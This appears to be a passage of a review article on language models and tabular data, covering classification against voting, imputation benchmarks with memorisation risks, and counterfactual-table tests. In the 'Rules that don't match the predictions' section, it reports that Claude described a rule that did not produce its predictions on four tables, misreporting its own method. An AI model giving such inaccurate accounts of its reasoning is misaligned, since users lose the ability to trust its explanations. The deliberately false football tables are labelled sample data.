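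If language models classify by similarity, a simple vote among similar rows should do about as well. Wang, Nie and colleagues (*Beyond the Vote*, 2026) tested this on 19 public datasets with the column names visible. They found the eight labeled rows most similar to each test row, then predicted its label either by showing those rows to one of four open models or by taking a vote of their labels, with closer rows counting for more. Voting was right 85.5% of the time, compared with 85.3% for the best model, Gemma 3 27B. The other three models did significantly worse than voting.

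The models were useful mainly when the eight rows disagreed. With a four-to-four split, three of the models beat the vote, Gemma by 3.6 points. That advantage may not come from in-context learning, because the names gave the models access to world knowledge and the datasets may have been in their training data. Even with these possible advantages, none of the models beat the vote overall.

### Rules that don't match the predictions

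A language model can also explain its predictions, and a correct explanation would show that it had found the pattern. In a separate experiment on the two-column tables, Garnelo and Czarnecki gave Claude 160 labeled points and asked it to label 40 more, describe the rule it had used and write that rule as a formula. They drew the formula's boundary and compared it by eye with the real one.

| Predictions match the data | Stated rule matches the data | Tables |
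|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 6 |
| yes | no | 4 |
| no | no | 10 |

The rule Claude stated was wrong for 14 of the 20 tables. For four of those, its predictions still fit the data, so it can't have made them by following that rule and clearly misreported its method. For the other ten, the predictions were wrong too, and Claude may have followed the rule it stated. Asking for a formula may also have changed how Claude made its predictions.

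### How far the result extends

The main experiments used only one model, and Garnelo and Czarnecki ran Qwen only on the two-column tables, so the paper doesn't show whether other models also get worse with more columns. The tables were small, partly because of cost. The input for the final runs cost about $940, and a table with 100,000 rows and 20 columns would not fit in Claude's prompt. Each request also had a 60-second time limit, which probably left little time for working through the data in writing.

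Garnelo works for Fundamental Technologies, which develops a tabular foundation model called Nexus, and the paper recommends purpose-built tabular models over language models, so an independent replication would be useful. It should be easy, because the paper includes the prompt and the code for the synthetic tables, and the comparison methods are standard and free.

### Whether more examples help

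*Robustness is Important* (Liu, Yang and Adomavicius, 2025) tested a similar problem with a numerical answer. Its synthetic datasets have ten columns, and the target is a weighted sum of them plus a little noise. The table shows the average absolute error on one kind of data. On that data, always predicting the average gives an error of 1.59, and linear regression trained on 4,000 rows gives 0.08.

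| Examples in the prompt | GPT-4o mini | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.87 | 1.05 |
| 20 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| 500 | 0.78 | 0.10 |

GPT-4o mini learned from the first 10 or 20 examples but gained almost nothing from the next 480. TabPFN, the tabular foundation model, cut its error by 85% with the extra examples. The small difference between the two models' errors at 10 examples means little, because TabPFN's error varied a lot between datasets and GPT-4o mini's was measured on only one.

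GPT-4o mini was also sensitive to changes that should make no difference. With ten examples, renaming the columns from "X0" to "First_Variable" and so on changed its error by 82%. Liu and colleagues don't report whether the error rose or fell, but if it rose, the model was no better than predicting the average. Reversing the order of the examples raised the error from 0.87 to 1.48, and telling the model to ignore the order lowered it only to 1.26. Reordering the training rows of a random forest, a collection of decision trees, changed its results by about 0.15%.

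These effects were much smaller with 500 examples. The new names changed the error by 6% and the new order by 2%, though renaming still changed it by 29% on another kind of data. Neither set of names means anything, so if a model does worse after the columns of a real table are renamed, the drop may not be entirely due to lost meaning.

*MachineLearningLM* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that newer models also gained little from extra examples. The researchers removed the column names from 32 public datasets and converted the numbers to integers from 0 to 999. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

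| Labeled rows | GPT-5 mini | o3-mini | MachineLearningLM | Nearest neighbors | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 57.8 | 57.0 | 58.4 | 55.3 | 59.1 |
| 64 | 60.4 | 59.6 | 70.0 | 65.9 | 71.4 |
| 512 | 62.5 | 58.8 | 75.3 | 71.1 | 77.7 |

With eight rows, the methods were within four points of each other. With 512, the random forest led GPT-5 mini by 15 points.

Dong and colleagues made MachineLearningLM by further training the small open model Qwen2.5-7B on about three million synthetic prediction tasks with 5 to 50 columns. The original Qwen model reached only 60.1% with 512 rows. The further training brought the model close to the random forest, so the weakness is not inherent in reading tables as text. Ordinary training seems to include too few tasks of this kind.

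### Better results from newer models

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *Variable names provide priors* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tested five models from different developers, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, on 20 scientific and engineering datasets with 4 to 30 columns. Recall is unlikely for most of the datasets, because six were released after every model's training cutoff and another eleven had never been public. The models had to predict a number directly, without tools or extended reasoning.

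The study measures performance by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. Without names, the models improved steadily as the number of examples rose from 5 to 100. They matched conventional methods at 5 and 10 examples but fell behind TabPFN from 25 on. Names raised the median R² by 0.34 with 5 examples but by only 0.04 with 100, where the models scored 0.865 with names. That implies a score of about 0.82 without them, so with 100 examples the models got nearly all of their accuracy from the numbers.

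Ma and colleagues also tested the models on formulas from physics and engineering in which two inputs play different roles. When neutral descriptions replaced the inputs' names, five informative examples brought the predictions close to the true formula (0.86 on a scale where 1 is an exact match). When the examples followed a false version with the roles swapped, the predictions matched that version equally closely. Knowledge of physics would have favored the true formula, so the models must have learned from the examples.

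These results are hard to reconcile with a general inability to learn from unnamed columns. A better model can't explain the difference, because Claude Opus 4.5 is older than the version that Garnelo and Czarnecki tested. Their set-up also differed from that of Ma and colleagues, who asked for one prediction at a time, kept the original columns instead of mixing them, and used numerical targets, for which an approximate answer still earns credit. Ma and colleagues also don't report how the results without names vary with the number of columns, so the median could hide a decline on the wider tables. Repeating the random-projection experiment on Ma and colleagues' datasets, with one test row per prompt, would help to explain the difference.

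### Models that can run code

All of these experiments required the model to produce the predictions itself. A model with access to a Python interpreter can instead load the table and fit a standard classifier, which takes two lines:

```
classifier = LogisticRegression().fit(X_train, y_train)
predictions = classifier.predict(X_test)
```

The accuracy is then that of logistic regression, and adding columns causes no more trouble than it would for anyone else using the method. The model chooses a suitable method, prepares the data and writes code that works. These skills differ from inferring a pattern from rows in a prompt, and both Liu and colleagues and Garnelo and Czarnecki deliberately excluded them from their tests. A poor result in those tests therefore does not show that an AI agent with tools would analyze the same table badly.

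How much running code helps depends on the model. In *CME-SpectrumBench* (2026), a test of how well models analyze spectra from physics experiments, Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 did much better when they could run Python code on the CSV data than when they answered directly, while Qwen3's performance changed little. Analyzing spectra is a different task from classifying rows, so the size of the gain may differ for classification.

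Using code also changes how contamination can affect a score, because a classifier fitted only to the labeled rows contains no memorized test labels, even if the language model that wrote the code has memorized them. To be sure that a score comes from the classifier, a tester would have to run the code separately and check that its predictions match those the model submitted.

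## Filling in missing values

The Titanic file gives no age for 177 passengers, so an analyst who needs ages must either drop those passengers or impute the missing values, which means filling them in with guesses. Researchers can't check these guesses against the file, so they test a method by hiding some known values and measuring how close its guesses come to them.

Imputation tests on public tables are especially vulnerable to recall, because the model may have to supply any cell, rather than only the label as in classification, and every copy of the file shows the answer next to the rest of its row. The procedure is essentially the feature completion test, in which Bordt and colleagues treat correct answers as evidence of memorization. On an imputation benchmark, the same answers count as skill, so GPT-4's recall of hidden cells in Pima Diabetes would have looked like nearly perfect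 imputation.

### Why values are missing

How hard a missing value is to estimate depends partly on why it is missing, and statisticians distinguish three mechanisms. The examples about body weight come from *An Interdisciplinary and Cross-Task Review on Missing Data Imputation* (Fan, 2026).

| Mechanism | What determines whether a value is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing completely at random (MCAR) | nothing in the table | a computer fault wipes out random answers |
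| Missing at random (MAR) | other values, which are known | men withhold their weight more often than women, whatever they weigh |
| Missing not at random (MNAR) | the missing value itself, or something nobody recorded | heavier people withhold their weight more often |

Let *X* be the complete table, *X*obs its known part, and *M* the pattern of missing cells. If values are missing completely at random (MCAR), P(*M* | *X*) = P(*M*). If they are missing at random (MAR), P(*M* | *X*) = P(*M* | *X*obs). If they are missing not at random (MNAR), neither equation holds.

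Values missing not at random (MNAR) are the hardest case because the known values are a skewed sample. If heavy people don't report their weight, a method that learns from those who did will guess too low, and nothing in the table reveals the mistake. Someone who knows from another source how much people weigh could correct for it, and so could a model that has memorized the original file.

### Measuring the error

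The usual measure for numbers is the normalized root mean square error (NRMSE):

NRMSE = √(average of (guess − true value)²) / (largest value in the column − smallest value)

Suppose ages in a table run from 0 to 80 and the hidden ages are 38, 26 and 35. A method fills in 30, 30 and 35, so its errors are −8, 4 and 0. The average squared error is 80/3 ≈ 26.7, its square root is about 5.2, and dividing by the age range of 80 gives an NRMSE of 0.065.

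An NRMSE of 0 is perfect. Always guessing the midpoint of a column's range gives errors of at most half the range, so any method with an NRMSE above 0.5 does worse than guessing the midpoint.

### How the methods work

Conventional methods learn from the other rows of the same table. Nearest-neighbor imputation (kNN) finds the rows most similar to the incomplete one and averages their values. MICE, short for multivariate imputation by chained equations, works through the table column by column:

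1. Put a rough guess, such as the column average, in every gap.
2. Take one column and fit a regression that predicts it from the others, using the rows where its value is known.
3. Replace the guesses in that column with the regression's predictions.
4. Do the same for the next column, and keep cycling until the guesses settle.

If Mrs. Cumings's age were missing, MICE would model how age relates to class, sex and fare among the other passengers and use that to predict hers. missForest follows the same steps but uses a random forest instead of a regression, so it can capture nonlinear relationships.

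The simplest way to fill in a missing value with a language model is to prompt it with only the incomplete row, as *Had enough of experts?* (Selby, Iwashita and colleagues, 2024) does. The model can't learn from other rows, so anything it gets right beyond luck must come from world knowledge or recall. Other prompts include more of the table. *LLM-Forest* (2024) adds similar rows and column descriptions, and takes a majority vote over the answers to several such prompts.

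*LDI* (2025), a method for tables that contain a lot of text, illustrates the use of world knowledge in imputation with a model that infers a missing city from a phone number. It attributes the answer to the model's understanding of phone number patterns. But a phone number also identifies a single business, so on a public table the model could be recalling the listing. *CACTI* (2025) avoids this problem by training an imputer on the table itself and giving it a numerical summary of the meaning of each column's name and description, which contains no cell values to recall.

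### Five language models against six other methods

In *Large Language Models for Missing Data Imputation*, Mangussi, Pereira and colleagues (2026) compared methods on 20 public and nine synthetic datasets. They tested five language models, all from 2025, against kNN, MICE, missForest, the tabular foundation model TabPFN, a neural network called SAEI, and SoftImpute, which assumes that a few underlying factors explain most of the table. They hid 5%, 10% or 20% of the values under each of the three mechanisms. For MNAR, they made the highest values the most likely to be hidden.

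The public datasets were chosen because they were expected to be in the language models' training text. Gemini was asked to suggest 20 tables from healthcare, finance, law and education, on the assumption that a model is likely to suggest tables from its training text. The list includes Iris, Wine and Pima Diabetes.

Each prompt included the dataset's name, a window of at most 40 rows and 10 columns, and instructions not to run code. Web search was off. If a model failed three times to return a usable table, the researchers filled the gaps with column averages.

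The table shows the NRMSE on the public datasets, averaged over the three missing rates.

| Method | MCAR | MAR | MNAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 0.169 | 0.215 | 0.322 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.172 | 0.182 | 0.358 |
| Devstral 2 | 0.225 | 0.220 | 0.416 |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 0.231 | 0.217 | 0.430 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 0.236 | 0.231 | 0.421 |
| missForest | 0.217 | 0.253 | 0.437 |
| MICE | 0.226 | 0.245 | 0.447 |
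| kNN | 0.229 | 0.256 | 0.497 |
| SAEI | 0.309 | 0.333 | 0.473 |
| SoftImpute | 0.296 | 0.329 | 0.649 |
| TabPFN | 0.311 | 0.361 | 0.671 |

Gemini and Claude did significantly better than all the conventional methods. The other three language models did about as well as missForest and MICE under MCAR and slightly better otherwise. Gemini and Claude's advantage was small when few values were missing. With 5% missing under MCAR, Gemini's error was 0.150 and MICE's was 0.174. With 20% missing, the gap widened to 0.185 versus 0.292 because there were fewer known values for MICE to use.

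Some of the baselines look weaker than they should. If the researchers measured each range over the whole column, SoftImpute and TabPFN did worse under MNAR than always guessing the midpoint of the range would. The researchers ran TabPFN with default settings and describe its use for imputation as new. They ran missForest with only ten trees per forest, whereas 100 is a common default.

A model can also beat missForest on public tables without outside knowledge. *One Pipeline, Many Transformers* (2025) presents TabImpute, a model built for tables instead of text. It beat missForest in 326 of 462 comparisons across 42 public datasets.

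But Gemini and Claude probably did use outside knowledge when they beat the conventional methods, because they apparently had much less data to work from. The number of prompts per dataset implies that the models were given only the test rows, a fifth of the table. Pima Diabetes, for example, has about 154 test rows, and the researchers used four prompts, just enough to cover them in windows of 40 rows. The conventional methods could presumably learn from the other four fifths as well.

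### Do the best results follow the most famous tables?

If that knowledge were mostly recall, the language models should do best on the tables they are most likely to have memorized. The results for individual datasets fit this only partly. On seven of the 20 datasets, at least one language model beat the conventional methods under every mechanism and missing rate. These seven include Iris and Wine, but also less famous tables, such as one on students' knowledge and one on breast cancer patients in Coimbra.

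On the much better known Wisconsin breast cancer data, no language model performed best under any condition, although Claude Opus 4.6, a later model than the one tested here, appeared to recognize a breast cancer table in the withheld-class test. Mangussi and colleagues attribute this result to the table's width, because its 31 numeric columns had to be split over several windows. The table also suited the conventional methods. Its columns include the radius, perimeter and area of cell nuclei, so a regression can calculate one from the others almost exactly, which leaves little room for recall to improve the results.

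Selby and colleagues looked more directly for a link between recognition and accuracy. They had tested four older open models on 64 public datasets, and most did worse than filling in the column's average or most common value. On some datasets, however, the models were suspiciously accurate. The researchers then gave GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 2 70B one row from each of 11 datasets, without column names, and asked which dataset it came from. GPT-3.5 named six, Gemini five and Llama two. All three recognized Titanic and at least one of the datasets with suspiciously accurate results, but they rarely recognized datasets on which imputation had been poor.

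This only weakly supports the suspicion of recall. The test covered just eleven datasets, and Llama was the only model in it that was also tested on imputation. A model that can name a dataset can't necessarily supply the values in its cells.

### The reversal on synthetic tables

Mangussi and colleagues' main evidence that prior knowledge matters comes from the synthetic data, which no model can have seen. They compared the two best language models with the two best conventional methods on it. The table shows these results alongside the averages for the public data.

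| Method | MCAR: public | MCAR: synthetic | MAR: public | MAR: synthetic | MNAR: public | MNAR: synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 0.169 | 0.208 | 0.215 | 0.239 | 0.322 | 0.422 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.172 | 0.225 | 0.182 | 0.257 | 0.358 | 0.433 |
| missForest | 0.217 | 0.188 | 0.253 | 0.224 | 0.437 | 0.425 |
| MICE | 0.226 | 0.169 | 0.245 | 0.160 | 0.447 | 0.429 |

On synthetic data, MICE and missForest performed best under MCAR and MAR, and all four methods were practically tied under MNAR. The reported spread around each synthetic error figure was large, at about 0.10 to 0.15. The researchers conclude that the language models' success depends on knowledge from their training text, and that the models offer little advantage without it.

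The reversal is real, but much of it comes from a drop in MICE's error rather than from what the language models know. Under MCAR, Gemini went from 0.057 ahead of MICE to 0.039 behind, a swing of 0.096. MICE's own error fell by 0.057, which is more than half of that swing. Under MAR, MICE accounts for 0.085 of a swing of 0.109. MICE doesn't rely on recall, so the synthetic tables must suit it better.

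This is because the researchers generated the tables with a standard function, `make_classification`, which can create columns that are weighted sums or exact copies of other columns. Three of the nine tables have "repeated" in their names. A regression finds such relationships easily, while a language model has to infer them from only 40 rows at a time. In the wider tables, a column and its copy could end up in different windows.

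The MNAR results are better evidence for outside knowledge. MICE's error was about the same on both kinds of data, while Gemini's rose by 0.100 on the synthetic tables and Claude's by 0.075. One would expect this if the models knew from elsewhere that a column contains higher values than those still visible. They could know this from general facts about cholesterol or income, or from recalling the file itself. The synthetic tables have neither meaningful columns nor a public original, so they remove both sources at once and can't show which one the models had been using.

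The choice of datasets may also have skewed the results, because Gemini listed the public tables it was then tested on and may have favored ones it recalls well. Claude, the closest competitor, had similar results, which suggests that the list gave Gemini no particular advantage over Claude, but a list generated by a language model probably favors language models in general. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well these models would fill in an ordinary table from a hospital or a company. Mangussi and colleagues state in their conclusion that the advantage doesn't carry over to private data, but they didn't test any private data.

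They also examined hallucination by counting how often a model's answers were unusable and had to be replaced with the column average. On synthetic data, this happened in 15% of cases for GPT-4.1 Nano and never for Gemini or Claude. But the count includes only faulty output, such as a missing column, so it would miss a made-up number in the right format.

### Exact answers and near misses

NRMSE can't distinguish recall from good estimates because it combines all the errors into one number. Suppose a model estimates as well as MICE does on the public data under MCAR (0.226), but also recalls a share *r* of the hidden cells exactly. Its error would be

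0.226 × √(1 − *r*)

To reach Gemini's score of 0.169, a model relying on recall would need to fill in about 44% of the cells exactly (*r* ≈ 0.44). A model that recalled nothing but made every error a quarter smaller would get the same score, even though it might get hardly any cells exactly right.

Such studies could therefore easily also report how often the model's answer matches the hidden value to the last digit in columns with many decimals. Frequent exact matches would be strong evidence of recall, unless the values can be worked out from other columns. Even if exact matches are rare, the model may still have partial knowledge of the data, such as the typical measurements of each species in Iris.

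### A comparison that would separate the causes

A tester could measure how much each source of information contributes by running the same methods on several versions of one table and on a new table.

| Version | Can recalled cells help? | Can world knowledge help? |
|---|---|---|
| Real names, original values | yes | yes |
| Real names, changed values | no | yes |
| Coded names, original values | only if the model recognizes the numbers | hardly |
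| Coded names, changed and rescaled values | no | no |
| Private or post-cutoff table, real names | no | yes |

The difference between the first two versions would estimate the effect of recall, and the difference between the second and fourth would estimate the effect of world knowledge. MICE should do about equally well on all four versions of the table, and if it doesn't, the changes have altered the problem. The new table would show whether the results hold outside famous data. Because that table may be easier or harder to fill in, results on it should be compared with those of MICE on the same table.

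Changing the values takes more care in imputation than in classification. In Bordt and colleagues' experiment, changes of about 1% were enough to stop the model from matching the row and looking up its label. In imputation, the value itself is the answer. If a tester changes Mrs. Cumings's fare from 71.2833 to 71.9833 and the model recalls the old fare, it is off by 0.70. Fares in the file run up to about 512, so the error is about 0.1% of the range, and the model still gets a nearly perfect score by recall.

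Larger random changes would solve this but weaken the relationships between columns. It may be better to fit a statistical model to the table and sample new rows from that model, keeping the real column names. The new passengers would have plausible ages and fares, related to each other roughly as in the original, but would not appear in any existing file. The tester would also have to leave the dataset's name out of the prompt.

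### Surveys newer than the model

Researchers have tried one part of this design, the post-cutoff table. In *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models*, Holtdirk, Ahnert and colleagues (2026) hid half of the answers to one survey question at a time, in samples of 500 people. They tested six open models, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b performed best. Its prompts could include 100 similar respondents who had answered the question.

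Their version of MICE fills in each missing value with the answer of a real respondent for whom the regression makes a similar prediction. It produces five completed tables so that the analysis reflects the uncertainty about the missing values. The researchers then tested whether the completed data correctly showed how strongly the survey answer is related to political ideology. The table shows the median error in that relationship for 140 questions from US surveys, with both variables scaled to a standard deviation of 1.

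| Method | MCAR | MAR | MNAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, no examples | 0.045 | 0.064 | 0.049 |
| gpt-oss-120b, 100 examples | 0.035 | 0.044 | 0.048 |
| MICE | 0.038 | 0.047 | 0.052 |
| TabPFN | 0.039 | 0.041 | 0.047 |
| Dropping incomplete rows | 0.040 | 0.046 | 0.062 |

When given examples, the language model performed about as well as MICE and TabPFN, and none of its differences from MICE was statistically significant. But its 95% confidence intervals were too narrow, containing the true value only 88% to 91% of the time. MICE's intervals contained it about 95% of the time under MCAR and MAR, and 88% under MNAR. TabPFN did well here, which suggests that it came last in Mangussi and colleagues' ranking more because of the set-up than because of the method.

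Several of the surveys came after gpt-oss-120b's training cutoff of June 2024. On a US health survey from late 2024, the model matched the conventional methods. On two US political surveys from July 2024 and January 2025, it fell behind MICE under almost every mechanism. The model may have done worse because it was less familiar with the data, but both surveys are about the same topic, and Holtdirk and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of the topic from that of the cutoff.

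The German election surveys of 2021 and 2025 are a closer match because the researchers used the same ten questions from both. Most of the language model set-ups had less reliable intervals for 2025 than for 2021. But gpt-oss-120b with 100 examples fell short of MICE even on the 2021 survey, so the training cutoff can't be the whole reason.

These results show that a language model can sometimes match MICE on data it hasn't seen, but there was no clear lead like the one Gemini and Claude had on famous tables. Recall could explain the difference, but so could the different models, the error measure, or the fact that opinions are harder to guess than measurements.

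A low NRMSE doesn't guarantee that a completed table is safe to analyze. In the same study, a variant of MICE based on decision trees predicted individual answers better than almost any other method, but it produced some of the largest errors in the final analysis under MCAR and MNAR. Always choosing the most likely answer makes people look more alike than they are.

### Schema-1

In May 2026, the company SchemaLabs reported lower errors for Schema-1, a model built for tables. In *Data Language Models*, Erol, Pezzoli and Kelahmet (2026) report a mean NRMSE of 0.163 for Schema-1 across the nine combinations of mechanism and missing rate, compared with 0.235 for Gemini and 0.302 for missForest. They argue that Schema-1 has no general knowledge of the world, so learning how a table's columns relate must be more useful for imputation than knowing what the columns mean.

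The paper's only new results are Schema-1's. It takes all the competitors' figures from Mangussi and colleagues, so it adds no new evidence about language models. The two sets of results are comparable only if SchemaLabs prepared the 20 tables and hid the cells in the same way as Mangussi and colleagues, and small differences in these steps can matter under MNAR. Schema-1 was also trained further for the task, whereas the language models were only prompted.

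The evidence for the argument about meaning comes from label prediction, where removing the column names lowered Schema-1's AUC from 0.9435 to 0.9318. Erol and colleagues report no such test for imputation. They also expect a larger advantage on private data, but they didn't test this.

Recall might also explain Schema-1's performance. Its training data include 307,000 real tables, some from public sources. Erol and colleagues excluded the benchmark datasets by "identifier-level blocklisting", which removes a table if its identifier is on a list. This misses copies under other names, and famous tables have many such copies. For instance, Pima Diabetes is called "diabetes" in the OpenML collection. Erol and colleagues don't mention searching for tables with the same contents.

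Two results make such a search worthwhile. When 5% of the values were missing, Schema-1's error rose only from 0.118 under MCAR to 0.146 under MNAR, while every other method's error was at least 1.7 times as high under MNAR as under MCAR. A model without outside knowledge should have particular trouble guessing high values it can't see. In label prediction on the Pima data, Schema-1 reached an AUC of 0.962, while seven earlier systems scored between 0.825 and 0.843. The similar scores of those seven systems suggest that the columns probably contain little more information about the label. Copies of the test data in the training tables could explain both results, as could a mistake in the evaluation.

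## Tables that contradict known facts

A tester can't easily tell from an imputation score whether a model recalled a value or estimated it well, because both lead toward the same answer. A counterfactual table, such as one that moves Mrs. Cumings to third class, can distinguish the two because recalling the real facts then gives the wrong answer.

The counterfactual gap is accuracy on the original table minus accuracy on the counterfactual version. Unlike the disguised tables in the classification experiments, a counterfactual table keeps the familiar names, so that the model will recognize them and the facts it recalls will conflict with those in the table.

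### Three meanings of "counterfactual"

Researchers use the word for three different designs.

| What the tester changes | Example |
|---|---|
| The facts | The table lists Mrs. Cumings in third class. What class did she travel in? |
| The rules of the task | Add the ages 38 and 26 in base 9. |
| Nothing, but the question imagines a different past | Would Mrs. Cumings have survived if she had traveled in third class? |

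The best-known tests with altered rules are in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), which changed one convention in each of 11 tasks that language models did well, such as addition, programming and judging chess openings. The addition task, for instance, used base 9, where the digits run from 0 to 8. In base 9, 5 plus 6 is one nine with 2 left over, so 15 plus 16 is 32 instead of 31. The method is the same as in base 10, but memorized sums give the wrong answer.

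A model could also fail because it hasn't understood the new rule, so Wu and colleagues added an easier check. For addition, the check asks only for the next number in the given base. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy in percent on two-digit sums.

| Prompt | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 82.3 | 23.4 | 100.0 | 38.4 | 63.0 |
| Think step by step | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
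| Step by step, 16 solved examples | 99.9 | 88.4 | 99.9 | 86.9 | 88.7 |
| Check: name the next number | 98.0 | 90.0 | 100.0 | 91.0 | 100.0 |

GPT-4 understood base 9 but rarely added correctly in it. It did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to 10 but rarely used. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models relied partly on procedures tied to familiar conditions. But GPT-4 could apply the procedure when shown examples, since 16 of them closed most of the gap between base 9 and base 10. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that addition may simply be harder in other bases.

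These models date from 2023, and the test measures something different from a counterfactual table. Failing at base 9 shows that a skill doesn't transfer well, whether or not the model has memorized any test answers. One of the 11 tasks does change facts. When Wu and colleagues rewrote the premises of logic problems to violate common sense, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 98.8% to 82.7%, a loss of 13 problems out of 81.

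In causal inference, a counterfactual question asks what would have happened if something had been different. Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Emerging Synergies in Causality and Deep Generative Models*, give the example "Would I have a headache had I not taken aspirin?" No table contains the answer, because only one of the two histories took place. Answering requires a model of what causes what. (The word has yet another use in *CRAFT* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a prompting method that has a model examine both a statement about a table and a reversed version of it.)

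### Early tests on Wikipedia tables

Researchers were altering tables before chatbots became common. In *Is My Model Using the Right Evidence?*, Gupta, Bhat and colleagues (2021) trained RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, to judge whether a table from Wikipedia supports or contradicts a sentence. RoBERTa's original training text included Wikipedia, so the model might already have stored the facts. The researchers made false tables by swapping rows between tables. For example, they gave the album *Breakfast in America* the running time of the film *Bridesmaids*, 125 minutes instead of 46.

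RoBERTa was right 72% of the time on the test tables. On altered tables, its accuracy was 70% where the correct label stayed the same and 44% where it flipped. But a second model, which saw only the sentences, fell from 61% to 28% on the flipped cases. The wording of the sentences evidently gave away many of the original labels, so relying on it led to wrong answers when the labels flipped.

To isolate the effect of stored knowledge, Gupta and colleagues counted the cases that the sentence-only model got wrong and that RoBERTa got right with the true table but wrong with the false one. These made up 11.8% of the test cases, and the researchers attribute them to knowledge from pretraining. However, their results also show the reverse pattern in 11.4% of cases, where the sentence-only model was again wrong but RoBERTa failed with the true table and succeeded with the false one. Stored facts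 should cause errors mainly with the false table, so most of the 11.8% may be noise.

*TABPERT* (Jain, Rai and colleagues, 2021) presented a tool for editing such tables by hand, which helps people avoid contradictions such as an album released before it was recorded. A RoBERTa model scored 79% on the original tables and 61% on the edited ones. Here too, a model given only the sentence lost about as much. The study also tested people, a control that later work would benefit from. They scored 85% on the original tables and 86% on the edited ones, so the edited tables were no harder for people to read.

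### A football database with false facts

Wang and Liu (2026), in *The Table Says Otherwise*, applied the idea to current language models with a benchmark called ContraTable. They started from a public Kaggle collection of football data covering more than 37,000 players and 400 clubs, and focused on transfers between 2023 and 2025. Models are likely to know many of the facts in the collection, such as where a famous club plays.

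They made the counterfactual copy as follows:

1. They exchanged categories one for one, so that every selected value moved and none stayed in place. These include countries' capitals and continents, clubs' countries and stadiums, and players' citizenship.
2. They changed linked fields together, such as a country's name and its code.
3. They shifted dates of birth and heights by small amounts.
4. They left the identification numbers, the links between tables and the records of transfers and games as they were.

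GPT-5.5 drafted question templates, which Wang and Liu reviewed. A program then filled in each template once for each database and computed the right answer from the data. This gave 214 matched pairs of questions at three levels.

| Level | Pairs | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | find one row in one table and read a value, sometimes with a simple calculation |
| 2 | 79 | follow links between tables to a row that the question identifies |
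| 3 | 74 | work out which rows matter, for example by ordering transfers by date, then compare, count or look up |

The paper describes these questions without printing a full example, so here is an invented one at Level 3, with altered tables:

```
Question: What is the capital of the country of the club that
Kylian Mbappé joined in his latest transfer before 2025?

date,player,to_club
2018-07-01,Kylian Mbappé,Paris Saint-Germain
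2024-07-01,Kylian Mbappé,Real Madrid

club,country
Paris Saint-Germain,Portugal
Real Madrid,Italy

country,capital
France,Madrid
Germany,Rome
Italy,Berlin
Portugal,Paris
Spain,Lisbon
```

The latest transfer took Mbappé to Real Madrid, which this database places in Italy, whose capital it gives as Berlin. A wrong answer can show where the model went astray:

| Answer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
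| Berlin | The model followed the tables throughout. |
| Madrid | It recalled both the club's country and the capital. |
| Rome | It read that the club is in Italy but recalled Italy's capital. |
| Lisbon | It recalled that the club is in Spain but read Spain's capital. |
| Paris | It used the earlier transfer. |

A model could make the last error just as easily on the original database, because the error doesn't come from a conflict between the table and what the model remembers.

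### Larger gaps when questions need several tables

Wang and Liu tested ten models. The table shows the counterfactual gap in percentage points for the six that did best on the original questions.

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Original accuracy at Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | -1.6 | 6.3 | 5.4 | 94.6% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 0.0 | 10.1 | 18.9 | 77.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.6 | 20.3 | 10.8 | 66.2% |
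| Gemma-4-E4B | -1.6 | 20.3 | 14.9 | 59.5% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 4.9 | 31.6 | 12.2 | 45.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 19.7 | 43.0 | 9.5 | 40.5% |

The better models read single cells almost perfectly, whether or not the contents were true. When a question required linking tables, all six models did worse on the false database. Wang and Liu also read the models' explanations and found many that justified an answer with real-world facts instead of the values in the table, but they don't give a count.

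Wang and Liu conclude that models rely more on memory as the reasoning gets harder. The results from Level 1 to Level 2 support this, but those from Level 2 to Level 3 mostly don't, since the gap grew for only one of the six models, GPT-5.4-Mini. They point out that a model with low accuracy on the original database has less room to drop. This doesn't fully explain the result, because Qwen3.5-9B's relative drop also shrank, from 23% of its original accuracy at Level 2 to 16% at Level 3. Another possible reason is that some Level 3 questions depend on counts or dates of transfers, which are the same in both databases.

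The number of questions is small, but GPT-5.4-Mini's drop at Level 3, from 57 correct answers to 43, is hard to attribute to chance. Gemini's correct answers fell from 70 to 66, or from 94.6% to 89.2%. If its two results differed only on those four questions, and each was equally likely to go either way, Gemini would do worse with the false database on all four one time in 16.

### Small models that answer before they explain

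The two commercial models are the cheap, fast versions in their families, and the largest open model has about nine billion parameters. ContraTable is therefore weak evidence of how often the strongest models of late 2026 would make the same mistakes.

The prompt probably also made the harder questions more difficult. It asks for a short answer followed by a brief explanation, and Wang and Liu did not tell the model to reason step by step. A model that writes the answer first has to make all the links between tables before it writes anything. If it could first write an intermediate step such as "Real Madrid, Italy", it would repeat the false fact just before needing it. Allowing such steps would be an easy change and might shrink the gap considerably.

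GPT-4o graded each whole reply against the right answer and supporting evidence, so a correct answer with a faulty explanation could count as wrong. This catches lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions. However, GPT-4o has also learned that Real Madrid plays in Spain, and might sometimes reject a reply for agreeing with a false table. It doesn't generally reject such replies, since two models got perfect scores on the false Level 1 questions. Wang and Liu revised the grading prompt several times after checking samples by hand, but they don't report how often GPT-4o's grades matched a human's. Because the right answers were computed by a program, the researchers could also have checked most of the short answers automatically and reported that score alongside GPT-4o's.

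### What the gap adds together

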